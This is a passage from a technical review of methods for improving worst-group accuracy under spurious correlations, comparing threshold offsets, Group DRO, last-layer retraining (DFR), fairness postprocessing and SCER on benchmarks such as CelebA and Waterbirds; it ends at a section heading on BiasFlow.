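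On CelebA, coverage is 83.0% for ERM and 87.3% for Group DRO. With two classes, coverage depends only on how a network ranks the images by their "blond" score, so Group DRO must have changed that ranking. The claim that Group DRO only moves the threshold is therefore false on CelebA, even though moving the threshold reproduces 90% of its gain in worst-group accuracy. The better ranking might come from using gender less or from recognising blond hair better, and coverage cannot distinguish between these explanations.

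Class reweighting multiplies the training loss of each class by a weight, typically larger for rarer classes, and trains the network from the start. Seo and Han found that the resulting networks fall on ERM's trade-off curve. Someone who wants this result can therefore train once with ERM and choose the threshold afterwards.

### LfF and JTT

Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT), two well-known robust methods that need no group labels for the training images, also fail to beat ERM on this measure. Both use one network's mistakes to decide which examples to emphasize when training a second.

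LfF trains the two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased towards easy cues such as gender, through the same kind of loss that Liu and colleagues use to guess the attribute. An example's weight in the second network's loss is

$$W(x,y) = \frac{\ell_B(x,y)}{\ell_B(x,y) + \ell_D(x,y)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the first, biased network and $\ell_D$ that of the second. The weight is close to 1 if the biased network fails where the second succeeds, which should be typical of examples where the easy cue is misleading.

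JTT trains an ERM network, collects the training examples that it misclassifies into an error set $E$, and trains again with each of those examples counted $\lambda$ times:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JTT}} = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

An ERM network makes mistakes for more than one reason. Some blond men are in the error set because the network relied on gender, while other people are in it because blond hair is rare and their hair colour is unclear. In the worked example, positives make up 15% of the data but 58% of the Bayes-optimal rule's errors. JTT with $\lambda = 50$ raises their share of the total training weight from 15% to 37%. The share for positives with $a=-1$ rises by a larger factor, from 1.5% to 16%, but JTT has still reweighted the classes as well as the groups.

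In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured how mixed such error sets are on Waterbirds, using image features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. JTT's error set contained 78.6% of the worst-performing group, but only 24.1% of the set belonged to that group. To obtain a cleaner set, they removed the feature directions that correspond to CLIP's text descriptions of the classes, so that the first classifier had to depend more on the background. They also corrected its training loss for class frequency, so that its mistakes would reflect the background and not the rarity of waterbirds. The worst group's share of the set rose to 44.3%, and the set contained 80.4% of the group. These figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

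Seo and Han report that LfF and JTT have no better coverage than ERM on CelebA. If either method raises worst-group accuracy there, a class offset on an ordinary network could offer as good a trade-off overall. The view is most convincing here because LfF's extra network and JTT's second round of training bring no measurable benefit that adjusting a threshold could not.

### Separate factors for clusters and attribute values

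Seo and Han also tried factors that vary with the input, instead of using one factor per class for all images. In the cluster-wise version, a test image gets the factors of the cluster nearest to it in feature space. This version can improve both robust and average accuracy because it can predict "blond" more readily in one region of that space without doing so everywhere.

The attribute-specific version uses separate factors for men and women. Seo and Han trained an attribute estimator on a small number of labelled images and used its guesses to choose the factors. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 88.5%, against 88.4% for Group DRO, so an ERM network can match Group DRO's full gain without changing its weights.

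Unlike a class offset, the attribute-specific factors can cancel the effect of gender on the scores. The 88.5% is therefore evidence that the original network had learned enough about hair to classify most blond men correctly once the scores are corrected for gender. It does not show that Group DRO leaves the use of gender unchanged, because Group DRO might produce the same correction inside the network, without a separate estimator at test time.

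### Equal scores and equal mechanisms

Seo and Han infer from the strong performance of scaled ERM that existing methods "may also not actually learn debiased representations". Nobody thinks ERM's features are free of the spurious attribute, so if scaled ERM does as well as a robust method, the robust method's accuracy does not prove that its features are better. This reasoning is sound, but equal accuracy is not evidence against better features either.

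Two classifiers can have the same worst-group accuracy but differ in how much they rely on the attribute. In the worked example, the rule that drops only the class prior scores 77.9% on the worst group and 96.6% on average. Another rule ignores the attribute and predicts positive whenever the core feature $u$ exceeds 0.73. It correctly classifies 77.9% of positives and 98.7% of negatives regardless of attribute, so its worst-group accuracy is also 77.9%, and its average is 95.6%. Changing the attribute flips 20.9% of the first rule's predictions and none of the second's.

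The difference between the two rules is visible in the four group accuracies. The first rule is less accurate on positives with $a=-1$ than on those with $a=+1$, while the second is equally accurate on both. Worst-group accuracy does not show this difference, and neither does a trade-off curve of worst-group against average accuracy.

The tie is also less surprising because scaled ERM, unlike plain ERM, needs a validation set with group labels to choose the factor. Group DRO uses far more of these labels, one for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images, but a single threshold can work well on average with few. With only 1% of the validation set, scaling still reached 79.2% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, although the standard deviation grew to 10.3 points.

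One per cent of CelebA's 19,867 validation images is about 199 photographs, and on average only two of them show blond men. Measured accuracy on two men can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the chosen threshold depends heavily on which two they are. A practitioner with one validation set gets only one draw from the distribution of results, and a result one standard deviation below the mean would be 69%. Setting the offset from class frequencies needs no group labels, but the network's calibration limits how well it works.

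### The parallel in fairness research

Algorithmic fairness researchers have had a similar dispute for longer. Many of them want a classifier to satisfy equalised odds, which means its accuracy on each label is the same for every demographic category. On CelebA, it would have to be equally accurate on blond men and blond women, and equally accurate on non-blond men and non-blond women. The simplest method, postprocessing, trains a model normally and then sets a different threshold for each category, which is an attribute offset. Hundreds of papers have proposed more elaborate alternatives that change the data or the training.

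Cruz and Hardt compared these alternatives with postprocessing in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They trained more than 11,000 models, mostly on US census survey data, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The main experiments used four racial categories. They combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods to make 20 training procedures, and ran each procedure with 50 random settings on every task.

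Such comparisons are difficult because one method may have a better underlying model and another may allow a larger gap in error rates between groups. Cruz and Hardt address this by "unprocessing", which means taking a model trained to be fair and choosing new thresholds to maximise accuracy alone. This shows how good the model's scores are without a fairness constraint. They then take the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set its thresholds again for each permitted gap.

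That one model matched or beat all the others on every task and at every permitted gap, within statistical error. Adjusting thresholds on a good model could reach every combination of accuracy and equality that the compute-intensive training methods achieved. One of the stronger methods took about ten times as long to train as the standard model it was built on.

Fairness training sometimes helped, but in an unexpected way, by producing better scores in general. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had gone through a fairness method. Postprocessing could then turn its better scores into greater equality. The coverage results on CelebA come from the same kind of comparison, in which every method gets its best thresholds and any remaining advantage comes from better scores.

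Smaller studies support the main result. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) studied four public policy problems in which an organisation can help only a fixed number of people. They chose thresholds for each category using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. These thresholds consistently removed the disparities, while the success of many other methods varied from problem to problem. They also point out that some apparently more complex methods only shift or stretch the scores within each category, which amounts to setting separate thresholds.

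The same approach works on image classifiers. In *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, Jang, Shi and Wang (2021) used CelebA, with attractiveness as the label and gender as the attribute. The logits of men and women had clearly different distributions, so a shared threshold produced different error rates. The best thresholds for the two genders lay on opposite sides of the default. A single threshold would not require the person's gender at test time, but it would reduce both fairness and accuracy. Newer work, such as *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), still uses thresholds on ERM logits, partly because finding them takes much less computation than retraining.

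Results for equalised odds may carry over only partly to worst-group accuracy, because the two criteria measure different things. Strict equality can force a classifier to do worse on the better-served groups, even by making some of its predictions random, which does not help the worst-served group. Cruz and Hardt explain that postprocessing with separate group thresholds is close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, measured by squared error. They consider this plausible for tabular survey data, where standard methods work very well, and leave images and text to future work. The condition seems less likely to hold for a network that fits its training images of blond men perfectly but misclassifies most new ones.

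Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested a fairness method called MinDiff on image benchmarks. MinDiff adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's scores for positive examples are distributed differently for the two attribute values. On Waterbirds, it penalises differences between the scores of waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Veldanda and colleagues then gave each model two thresholds, chosen so that the rates of missed positives differed by at most 10 percentage points, and compared the remaining errors.

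The result depended on network size. The Waterbirds model had a random layer of adjustable width and a trained linear classifier on top of fixed ResNet-18 features. At widths above about 400, it could fit all its training data. MinDiff then had almost no effect, because a model that classifies every training example correctly has no gap between backgrounds for the penalty to reduce. Group DRO lost its advantage on CelebA for the same reason.

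In smaller models, MinDiff did lower the error that remained after threshold correction. Unlike in the census experiments, training had improved the scores in a way that two thresholds could not reproduce. Large models could also benefit when they were kept from fitting the data perfectly. Flooding, which reverses the training step whenever the loss falls below a chosen level, gave the fairest models on CelebA, and early stopping gave the fairest on Waterbirds. So where robust training looks no better than a threshold, the network may have fitted its training data too well for the robust objective to have any effect.

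### Large pretrained models

Adjustments after training have become more attractive as models have grown, because retraining a large model takes a lot of compute and its features are often good already. Zhu and colleagues freeze CLIP's image features and train only a new final layer, which has less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. They split each class into two presumed groups, according to whether a first classifier labeled each example correctly. The final layer learns to predict these groups with a loss that includes the logarithm of each group's frequency, much like the logit correction described earlier. Zhu and colleagues then add up the weights of each class's groups, so the finished classifier doesn't need to predict groups at test time.

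Across five benchmarks, they report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that also need no group labels for the training data. An offset is central to the method, but the new final layer can also reweight features. The result therefore supports the view that an existing backbone can be good enough, but gives little evidence of how much adjusting the threshold alone would help on CLIP.

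Offsets also correct only for attributes someone has thought to include. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) points out that most tests of methods for frozen models use benchmarks with a single spurious attribute. In data with several such attributes, correcting for one left the others in place, even when the method received the true attribute. An offset that equalises accuracy for men and women in CelebA may likewise leave a network dependent on another cue, such as lighting or age, and worst-group accuracy over the four usual groups might not reveal that dependence.

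## The view that the features are sound and the fault lies in the final layer

An offset only shifts a network's scores, while a new final layer recombines the features behind them. Fitting a new final layer can therefore test whether an ERM network has learned the features it needs but weights them badly. Menon and colleagues argued for this view in their 2021 paper on overparameterised networks, which have far more parameters than training examples. They found that in some settings a network's bias against rare groups lies entirely in its final layer.

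### Clusters and shifted logits

Earlier results had suggested that large networks contributed to poor worst-group accuracy. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared ERM models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. Highly overparameterised models had the best average errors, 4.6% and 4.2%, but worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds regardless of model size. Small models trained with a reweighted loss had worst-group errors of 25.6% and 26.6%.

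Menon and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of such networks with t-SNE, which draws similar vectors close together in two dimensions, and the groups formed reasonably distinct clusters. They also plotted each group's logits separately and found a consistent shift between groups. The clusters suggest that a better classifier could separate the groups using the same features, although a two-dimensional plot cannot prove it. The shift suggests that an even simpler correction might work, which is to add a constant to the logits to cancel the shift.

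Last-layer retraining was tried as a correction for the clusters, for example on data with many dominant-group examples removed. An attribute offset was tried for the shift, with the thresholds chosen on validation data. Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training itself. After correction, larger networks could also have lower worst-group error than smaller ones, so the extra size had improved the features or scores in a way the uncorrected predictions did not show.

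The evidence on how model size affects worst-group accuracy is mixed. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes the relationship as incompletely understood. It cites one study in which wider ResNet-18 networks had lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and another in which more parameters helped.

### What a new final layer can do that an offset cannot

Suppose a backbone outputs only two features, the core feature $u$ and the attribute $a$ from the earlier worked example. The ERM final layer computes $3u + 2.20\,a - 1.73$. A class offset changes only the constant $-1.73$, so worst-group accuracy can reach at most 77.9%.

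Suppose we fit a new final layer on data with equal numbers from all four groups. The attribute carries no information about the label in these data, so the best weights are 3 for $u$ and 0 for $a$, with no constant. Accuracy is 93.3% in every group, and changing the attribute flips no predictions. The feature vector still contains $a$, so the network encodes the attribute as well as before but no longer uses it.

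An attribute offset does the same here but needs the attribute of each test input, which a final layer can often read from the features. If some linear function of the features recovers the attribute, so that $a = v \cdot z + k$, then subtracting an attribute offset $\lambda a$ from the score gives

$$w \cdot z + b - \lambda a = (w - \lambda v)\cdot z + (b - \lambda k)$$

The right-hand side is another linear function of $z$, so last-layer retraining can reproduce any attribute offset of this form. Encoding the attribute can be useful, because a final layer can subtract the influence of gender from its score only if the features contain information about gender.

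The backbone must also keep the core feature and the attribute separate. If it output only the single feature $3u + 2.20\,a$, a new final layer could rescale and shift that number but not separate its two parts, and the ceiling would again be 77.9%. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of good features, which requires that some linear classifier on those features do well at the task.

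An attribute offset can exactly cancel the attribute's effect only if each score is the sum of a class term and an attribute term. Networks trained on Waterbirds seem to come close to meeting this condition. Kirichenko and colleagues showed a network the bird alone, the background alone and the complete image, and the logits for the complete image were close to the sum of the other two. This result fits the consistent shift in logits that Menon and colleagues observed.

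### Deep feature reweighting

DFR turns the idea into a short procedure, which Kirichenko and colleagues carry out as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Pass held-out images or texts through the frozen backbone, save the feature vectors, and rescale every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all held-out examples of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
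4. Fit a logistic regression on this balanced subset, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws, ten times in all, and average the fitted weights.

For two classes, with labels $y_i$ coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and $m$ examples in the balanced subset, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\Big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\Big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

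The main version of DFR has only one setting to tune, the penalty strength $\lambda$. To choose it, the experimenters fit on half of the validation set and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the full set.

The penalty matters because the balanced subsets are small. On Waterbirds, the weights of 2,048 features are fitted to about 500 images. On CelebA, the validation set has about 180 blond men, which limits the balanced subset to about 720 images. A penalty on the weights' absolute values sets many of them to exactly zero, so the classifier can drop features that do not help. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging helps for a similar reason. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 85% with a single fit and 88.6% with the average of three.

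Held-out data matters because the backbone has already fitted the training examples almost perfectly. Blond men in the training set may therefore have different feature vectors from other blond men, and a final layer fitted to the training examples can fail on new ones. In plots by Nguyen and colleagues, Waterbirds images from the minority groups looked better separated from the majority when the network had not trained on them. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer on balanced training data instead of validation data, worst-group accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CelebA and 12.1 points lower on CivilComments.

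*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) reports that refitting the final layer on a held-out set can raise worst-group accuracy considerably, even when the worst group makes up only a small proportion of that set.

### DFR beside Group DRO

The table shows the worst-group accuracies, in percent, that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The share of the gain is DFR's improvement over ERM divided by Group DRO's.

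| Benchmark | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | DFR's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 109% |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 99% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 75% |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 101% |

Seo and Han's class offset alone gave 45% of the gain on Waterbirds and 90% on CelebA. DFR also refits the constant in the final layer, so part of its improvement may come from a class offset, possibly most of it on CelebA. On Waterbirds, much more of the improvement would come from the new weights, though the comparison across papers is rough because the networks differ.

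MultiNLI is the most informative of the four benchmarks because its classes are balanced, so removing a class prior cannot explain the 8.8-point gain in worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, compared with about four or five on the other three benchmarks. DFR thus helped the worst group with little harm to the rest, which a shift of the whole decision boundary would have been unlikely to do. DFR also scored three points below Group DRO on MultiNLI, its largest shortfall on any of the four.

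DFR and Group DRO were compared under somewhat different conditions. The Group DRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those Liu and colleagues quote, so they probably come from earlier publications rather than new training runs. DFR also fits its final layer on validation data, which Group DRO uses only to choose settings. When both methods fit on training data alone, DFR's share of the gain is 93% on Waterbirds, 80% on CelebA, 47% on MultiNLI and 17% on CivilComments. Much of DFR's success on the two text benchmarks therefore depends on examples the backbone has not seen.

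Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a much more limited adjustment, with one learned scaling factor per class. Its worst-group accuracy was only 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA. They say it failed because one factor per class cannot remove reliance on the attribute. That is correct, but Seo and Han raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 82.8% with one factor per class, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

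Kirichenko and colleagues tested a method that scales the final layer's weights. It fits the scaling factors to a class-balanced loss on the training set, while Seo and Han tune theirs on validation data. The network makes hardly any errors on the training set, which leaves little signal for fitting the factors, so the method's low scores are not evidence against a well-chosen class offset.

Networks can differ by 50 points in worst-group accuracy with their original final layers and still have features that are almost equally useful to a new one. The experimenters trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% under ERM and from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. The network that started at 24.1% ended at 88.0%.

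### Backbones trained without minority groups

In a more demanding test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the backbone without the minority groups, then fitted the final layer on a balanced subset of the training data that included them. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark | ERM, all groups | ERM, minority groups removed | Second network with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
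| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 8.4 | 66.5 |

The rise from 8.4% to 66.5% was on CivilComments. After the removal, every toxic comment in the backbone's training data mentioned an identity and no non-toxic comment did. Predicting toxicity in that data was the same as detecting a mention of an identity, and the network misclassified nearly all comments in the worst group. Its features still held enough other information about toxicity for a new final layer to come within 3.4 points of Group DRO.

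On CelebA, withholding blond men from the backbone's training even helped. The refitted network reached 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when the backbone had trained on the same blond men used to refit the final layer. Withheld examples are new to the backbone, so their features look like those of test examples. Withholding examples also helped on MultiNLI and CivilComments, while on Waterbirds the two versions were within half a point.

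Removing the minority groups from the training data made no difference to ERM's performance on MultiNLI. The network had apparently learned nothing from them that carried over to new sentences. *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings from other work, in which leaving an entire subgroup out of the training data sometimes had no effect on performance for that subgroup. The paper's own experiments vary the composition of training data across four vision and language models to find out when balance matters.

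### Where the useful features come from

A network trained on biased data may have got its good features from earlier training. The image networks above had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and the text networks on books and Wikipedia. For the image benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contribution of this earlier training from that of the biased data. All figures are worst-group accuracies after fitting a new final layer on balanced validation data.

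| Backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The benchmark only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

A backbone that had never trained on Waterbirds came within 4.2 points of the full result, while one trained only on Waterbirds did poorly. The dataset has only about 4,800 training images, too few to learn a good bird detector from scratch, so DFR's success on it is mostly evidence about ImageNet pretraining. CelebA better supports the view that ERM learns core features despite a spurious attribute, because a network trained on CelebA alone still reached 85.0%.

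The experiments with stacked pictures described earlier, where a digit on top gives away the label of the harder picture below, had a similar control. The experimenters trained a network on the top digits alone, so it could not have learned anything about the lower pictures. With a new final layer, this network still classified 92.5% of the lower pictures correctly when they were digits and 92.1% when they were clothing, but only 61.4% when they were cars and trucks, which is not far above guessing.

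When the top digit matched the label in every training image, only the networks with digits in both halves clearly beat this control, reaching 99%. The networks with clothing did about as well as the control. Their features worked for the lower picture, but training on it may have contributed nothing. When the top digit was misleading in 1% or 5% of the training images, the networks beat the control on all three kinds of picture, so a few exceptions to the correlation were enough for them to learn the harder feature well.

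The features also got worse as the correlation grew stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks to sort coloured digits into five classes, with one typical colour per class. A network trained with no link between colour and class scored 94.5% on the worst group. When 95% of digits had their class's colour, ERM scored 40.8% and DFR 91.6%. When all of them did, ERM scored 0% and DFR 77.3%. Retraining the final layer therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but when every digit had its class's colour, the result was still about 17 points below that of the network trained with no link.

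In another experiment, researchers trained a network on Waterbirds images in which background and bird always matched. On ordinary test images it scored 38.4% on the worst group, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without changing the final layer, it scored 94.0%. A network can therefore have low worst-group accuracy even though it recognises the birds well when the background doesn't interfere.

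They also trained a network only on images of birds against plain grey, so the training data had no link between background and label. On ordinary test images, its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 73.8% for a network trained on the standard Waterbirds images in the same experiment. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower worst-group accuracy about as much as a learned correlation does.

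### Comparing ERM features with Group DRO features

A tie between DFR and Group DRO doesn't show whether Group DRO's features would do better with a refitted final layer. Testing this requires freezing both backbones and refitting the final layer on each in the same way.

In 2022, Izmailov, Kirichenko and others compared ERM features with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO by measuring how well they served a new classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the ERM features were highly competitive on several problems with spurious correlations. This is the most direct support for the view that the fault lies in the final layer. However, "highly competitive" leaves room for small differences, and the comparison does not establish how strongly the features encode the spurious attribute.

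Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by applying Group DRO to the final layer alone. They split the training data in two, train the network by ERM on one part without group labels, and refit the final layer on the other with Group DRO. A whole network trained with Group DRO can memorise small groups, while a single linear layer has much less capacity to do so. On Waterbirds, the validation accuracy of whole-network Group DRO became unstable after about 100 epochs.

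Training the final layer on 30% of the Waterbirds training data gave better generalisation than training the whole network with Group DRO. Across the four benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues report results competitive with full Group DRO using only a fraction of the group labels. Most of the benefit of Group DRO may therefore come from its changes to the final layer, even when the whole network is trained.

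Kirichenko and colleagues report that, in the large comparison by Yang and colleagues, DFR also had the best average performance on benchmarks with spurious correlations when the attribute was unknown. The comparison ranked complete methods, so it supports DFR as a practical choice more than it shows which backbone is better.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as they retrained more of the network on the balanced validation sets. Retraining only the final layer gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Retraining the whole last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and training every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred images are too few to learn new features, though they are enough to weigh existing ones. The order could be different with a large balanced dataset.

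### How far a new final layer reduces reliance

Worst-group accuracy cannot show how much of DFR's gain comes from using the attribute less, so Kirichenko and colleagues also changed the backgrounds in ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes. They froze one ResNet-50 backbone and fitted several final layers to it. They trained the baseline layer on ordinary photographs and the DFR layer on images with objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

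Each test image was given seven other backgrounds, including paintings and plain colours, to measure how often the prediction changed. The flip rate was 12.5% with the baseline layer, 7.6% with the DFR layer, and 6.9% with a third layer fitted on both ordinary and random backgrounds. In a second test, the object came from one class and the background from another. The baseline predicted the background's class for 14.8% of images and the DFR layer for 11.2%. Since the backbone was the same throughout, changing only the final layer reduced the use of the background.

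About three-fifths of the flips remained, as did three-quarters of the predictions that matched the background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) bases its objection on this kind of residual effect, arguing that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy and still leave a model susceptible to spurious correlations.

The objection refutes the claim that refitting the final layer makes a network independent of the attribute, but it is much weaker against the claim that ERM features contain the information needed for good worst-group accuracy. Some of the remaining flips may also occur because a bird on a plain red background is an unusual image for any network, whether or not it associates backgrounds with classes.

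Refitting the final layer is more limited as a remedy for texture bias. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, counting how often the network chooses the shape. A standard ResNet-50 did so in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its final layer on stylised images, in which a program had replaced the original textures, and the figure rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%, so refitting achieved only about a fifth of the gain. The refitted network was more accurate on ordinary photographs than the fully retrained one, at 65.1% compared with 60.3%, but making a network rely mainly on shape would require retraining the backbone.

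A backbone may contain the right information even if a new final layer performs poorly. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, question whether the last layer's features are the best to use when the data change, and fit classifiers to the outputs of intermediate layers instead. A network may represent shape well halfway through and lose some of that information before the end. The fault would then lie in the later layers of the backbone, and neither adjusting the threshold nor replacing the final layer could correct it.

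## The view that robust training can change the features themselves

ERM stays about seven points behind Group DRO even with the threshold tuned on both networks. In Seo and Han's experiments, worst-group accuracy after scaling was 82.8% for ERM and 89.7% for Group DRO on CelebA, and 81.6% and 89.1% on Waterbirds. Robust training must have changed how the network scores images, possibly by changing the backbone.

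### How altered features move the trade-off curve

A class offset moves a network along its trade-off curve between worst-group and average accuracy. A backbone that encodes the attribute less, or the core feature better, changes the curve itself. In the earlier worked example, where the score is $3u + 2.20\,a$, worst-group accuracy is 77.9% after the best class offset. It would rise to 93.3% if the backbone dropped $a$. If the backbone kept $a$ but measured the core feature more clearly, with class means of $\pm 2$ instead of $\pm 1.5$, the score would become $4u + 2.20\,a$ and worst-group accuracy would rise to 92.7%.

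These changes help the worst group almost equally. A clearer core feature raises the whole curve, but changing the attribute still flips 6.8% of predictions. When the attribute is removed from the features, changing it flips none, but the highest average accuracy on natural data falls from 97.8% to 95.7% because the attribute is useful there.

But a new curve does not prove that the backbone changed, because a new final layer or offsets that vary with the input can also rank the images differently. When Seo and Han used separate factors for each cluster of feature vectors, the gap between ERM and Group DRO shrank to 2.8 points on CelebA and 1.5 on Waterbirds, with the ERM backbone unchanged.

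### SCER's account of worst-group error

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for worst-group error and base a training method, SCER, on it. The spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the difference between the average feature vectors of groups with the same label but different attributes, such as blond women and blond men. The core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is the difference between the averages of groups with the same attribute but different labels.

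The formula assumes two equally common classes and two attribute values. Features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$ in every group, and the training data contain almost no examples of the two minority groups. For a final layer with weights $w$, the worst-group error is then

$$E = \Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}} - w\cdot\Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right)$$

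No class offset can lower this error, because the two minority groups belong to different classes and have equal error rates. In the worked example, the formula gives 22.1%, the same error that remains after applying the best class offset.

The final layer can lower the error by giving $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ no weight, but this loses some of the core signal unless the core and spurious directions are at right angles. Suppose they are 30 degrees apart after the features are rescaled to have equal variance in every direction within a group. A final layer that ignores $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ then keeps only half of the core signal ($\sin 30°$). In the worked example, this would reduce accuracy from 93.3% to 77.3% in every group, and only a different backbone could restore it to 93.3%.

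*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) analyses a more extreme case, a two-layer linear model, and assumes that every neuron carries core and spurious information about equally. In this analysis, refitting the last layer doesn't change the model's weight on the spurious component. Real networks probably mix the two less, since a new last layer did lower the flip rate in the ImageNet background experiments described earlier.

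SCER trains the whole network with the Group DRO loss plus two terms taken from the formula:

$$L = L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,A(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,A(\Delta_{\text{core}}), \qquad A(\Delta)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{w_c\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{w_c^\top\Sigma w_c}}$$

Here $w_c$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. Training can reduce the spurious term by turning the weights away from $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ or by changing the backbone so that the group averages are closer together.

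In a two-class network, the weight vectors of the two classes point in nearly opposite directions, so their contributions to $A$ in the published formula largely cancel. If the code follows this formula, SCER's gains on two-class benchmarks may not come from the mechanism in the theorem.

### SCER's results and untuned baselines

The table gives the worst-group accuracies, in percent, that Park and colleagues report. Balanced Softmax builds the class frequencies into the training loss. The CivilComments results use the version of the dataset with 16 overlapping groups.

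| Benchmark | ERM | Balanced Softmax | DFR | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 74.1 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 83.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |

The baselines do not seem to use tuned thresholds. Park and colleagues describe a random search over each method's settings and choose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, but do not mention adjusting thresholds. They also take many baseline figures from earlier papers.

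Balanced Softmax is the closest method in the table to a class offset, although it trains the whole network. It achieves 72% of SCER's gain over ERM on CelebA and 73% on CivilComments, but only 23% on Waterbirds and almost nothing on MultiNLI, where the classes are balanced. DFR, which leaves the ERM backbone unchanged, comes within 0.2 points of SCER on Waterbirds and within one point on CelebA. The results on these two benchmarks therefore give little reason to think that SCER's gains required new features.

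The evidence for SCER looks stronger on MultiNLI, where it beat DFR by 8.3 points, a gap that a class offset cannot explain. But Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.7% with DFR on this benchmark, so part of the gap may reflect a weak DFR baseline. Park and colleagues also compared SCER with published results for Group DRO with early stopping, following the same experimental set-up. SCER scored 4.4 points higher on MultiNLI (77.9% against 73.5%), 1.0 higher on Waterbirds and 1.3 higher on CelebA.

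The effect of the two added terms is harder to isolate. SCER is the same as Group DRO when both are set to zero, and Park and colleagues report 89.0% for this case on CelebA. That figure and its standard deviation match the Group DRO result they took from an earlier paper, so the 89.0% probably does not come from a new run. Every version of SCER with at least one of the terms scored between 90.7% and 91.4%. On coloured digits, where they ran the baselines themselves, the two terms raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%.

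SCER had its largest lead when training excluded one of the four groups of coloured digits. The two classes were still nearly equal in size (15,249 and 14,751 images), so an offset based on class frequencies would be almost zero. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, which limits expected accuracy to about 75%. SCER reached 59.6% on the worst group, Group DRO 44.1% and ERM 9.7%. Reweighting cannot emphasise examples that are missing from the training data, so a method that shapes the features might well have an advantage here. However, the comparison did not include refitting the final layer, which recovered much of the lost accuracy in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits.

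### BiasFlow's penalty on group averages

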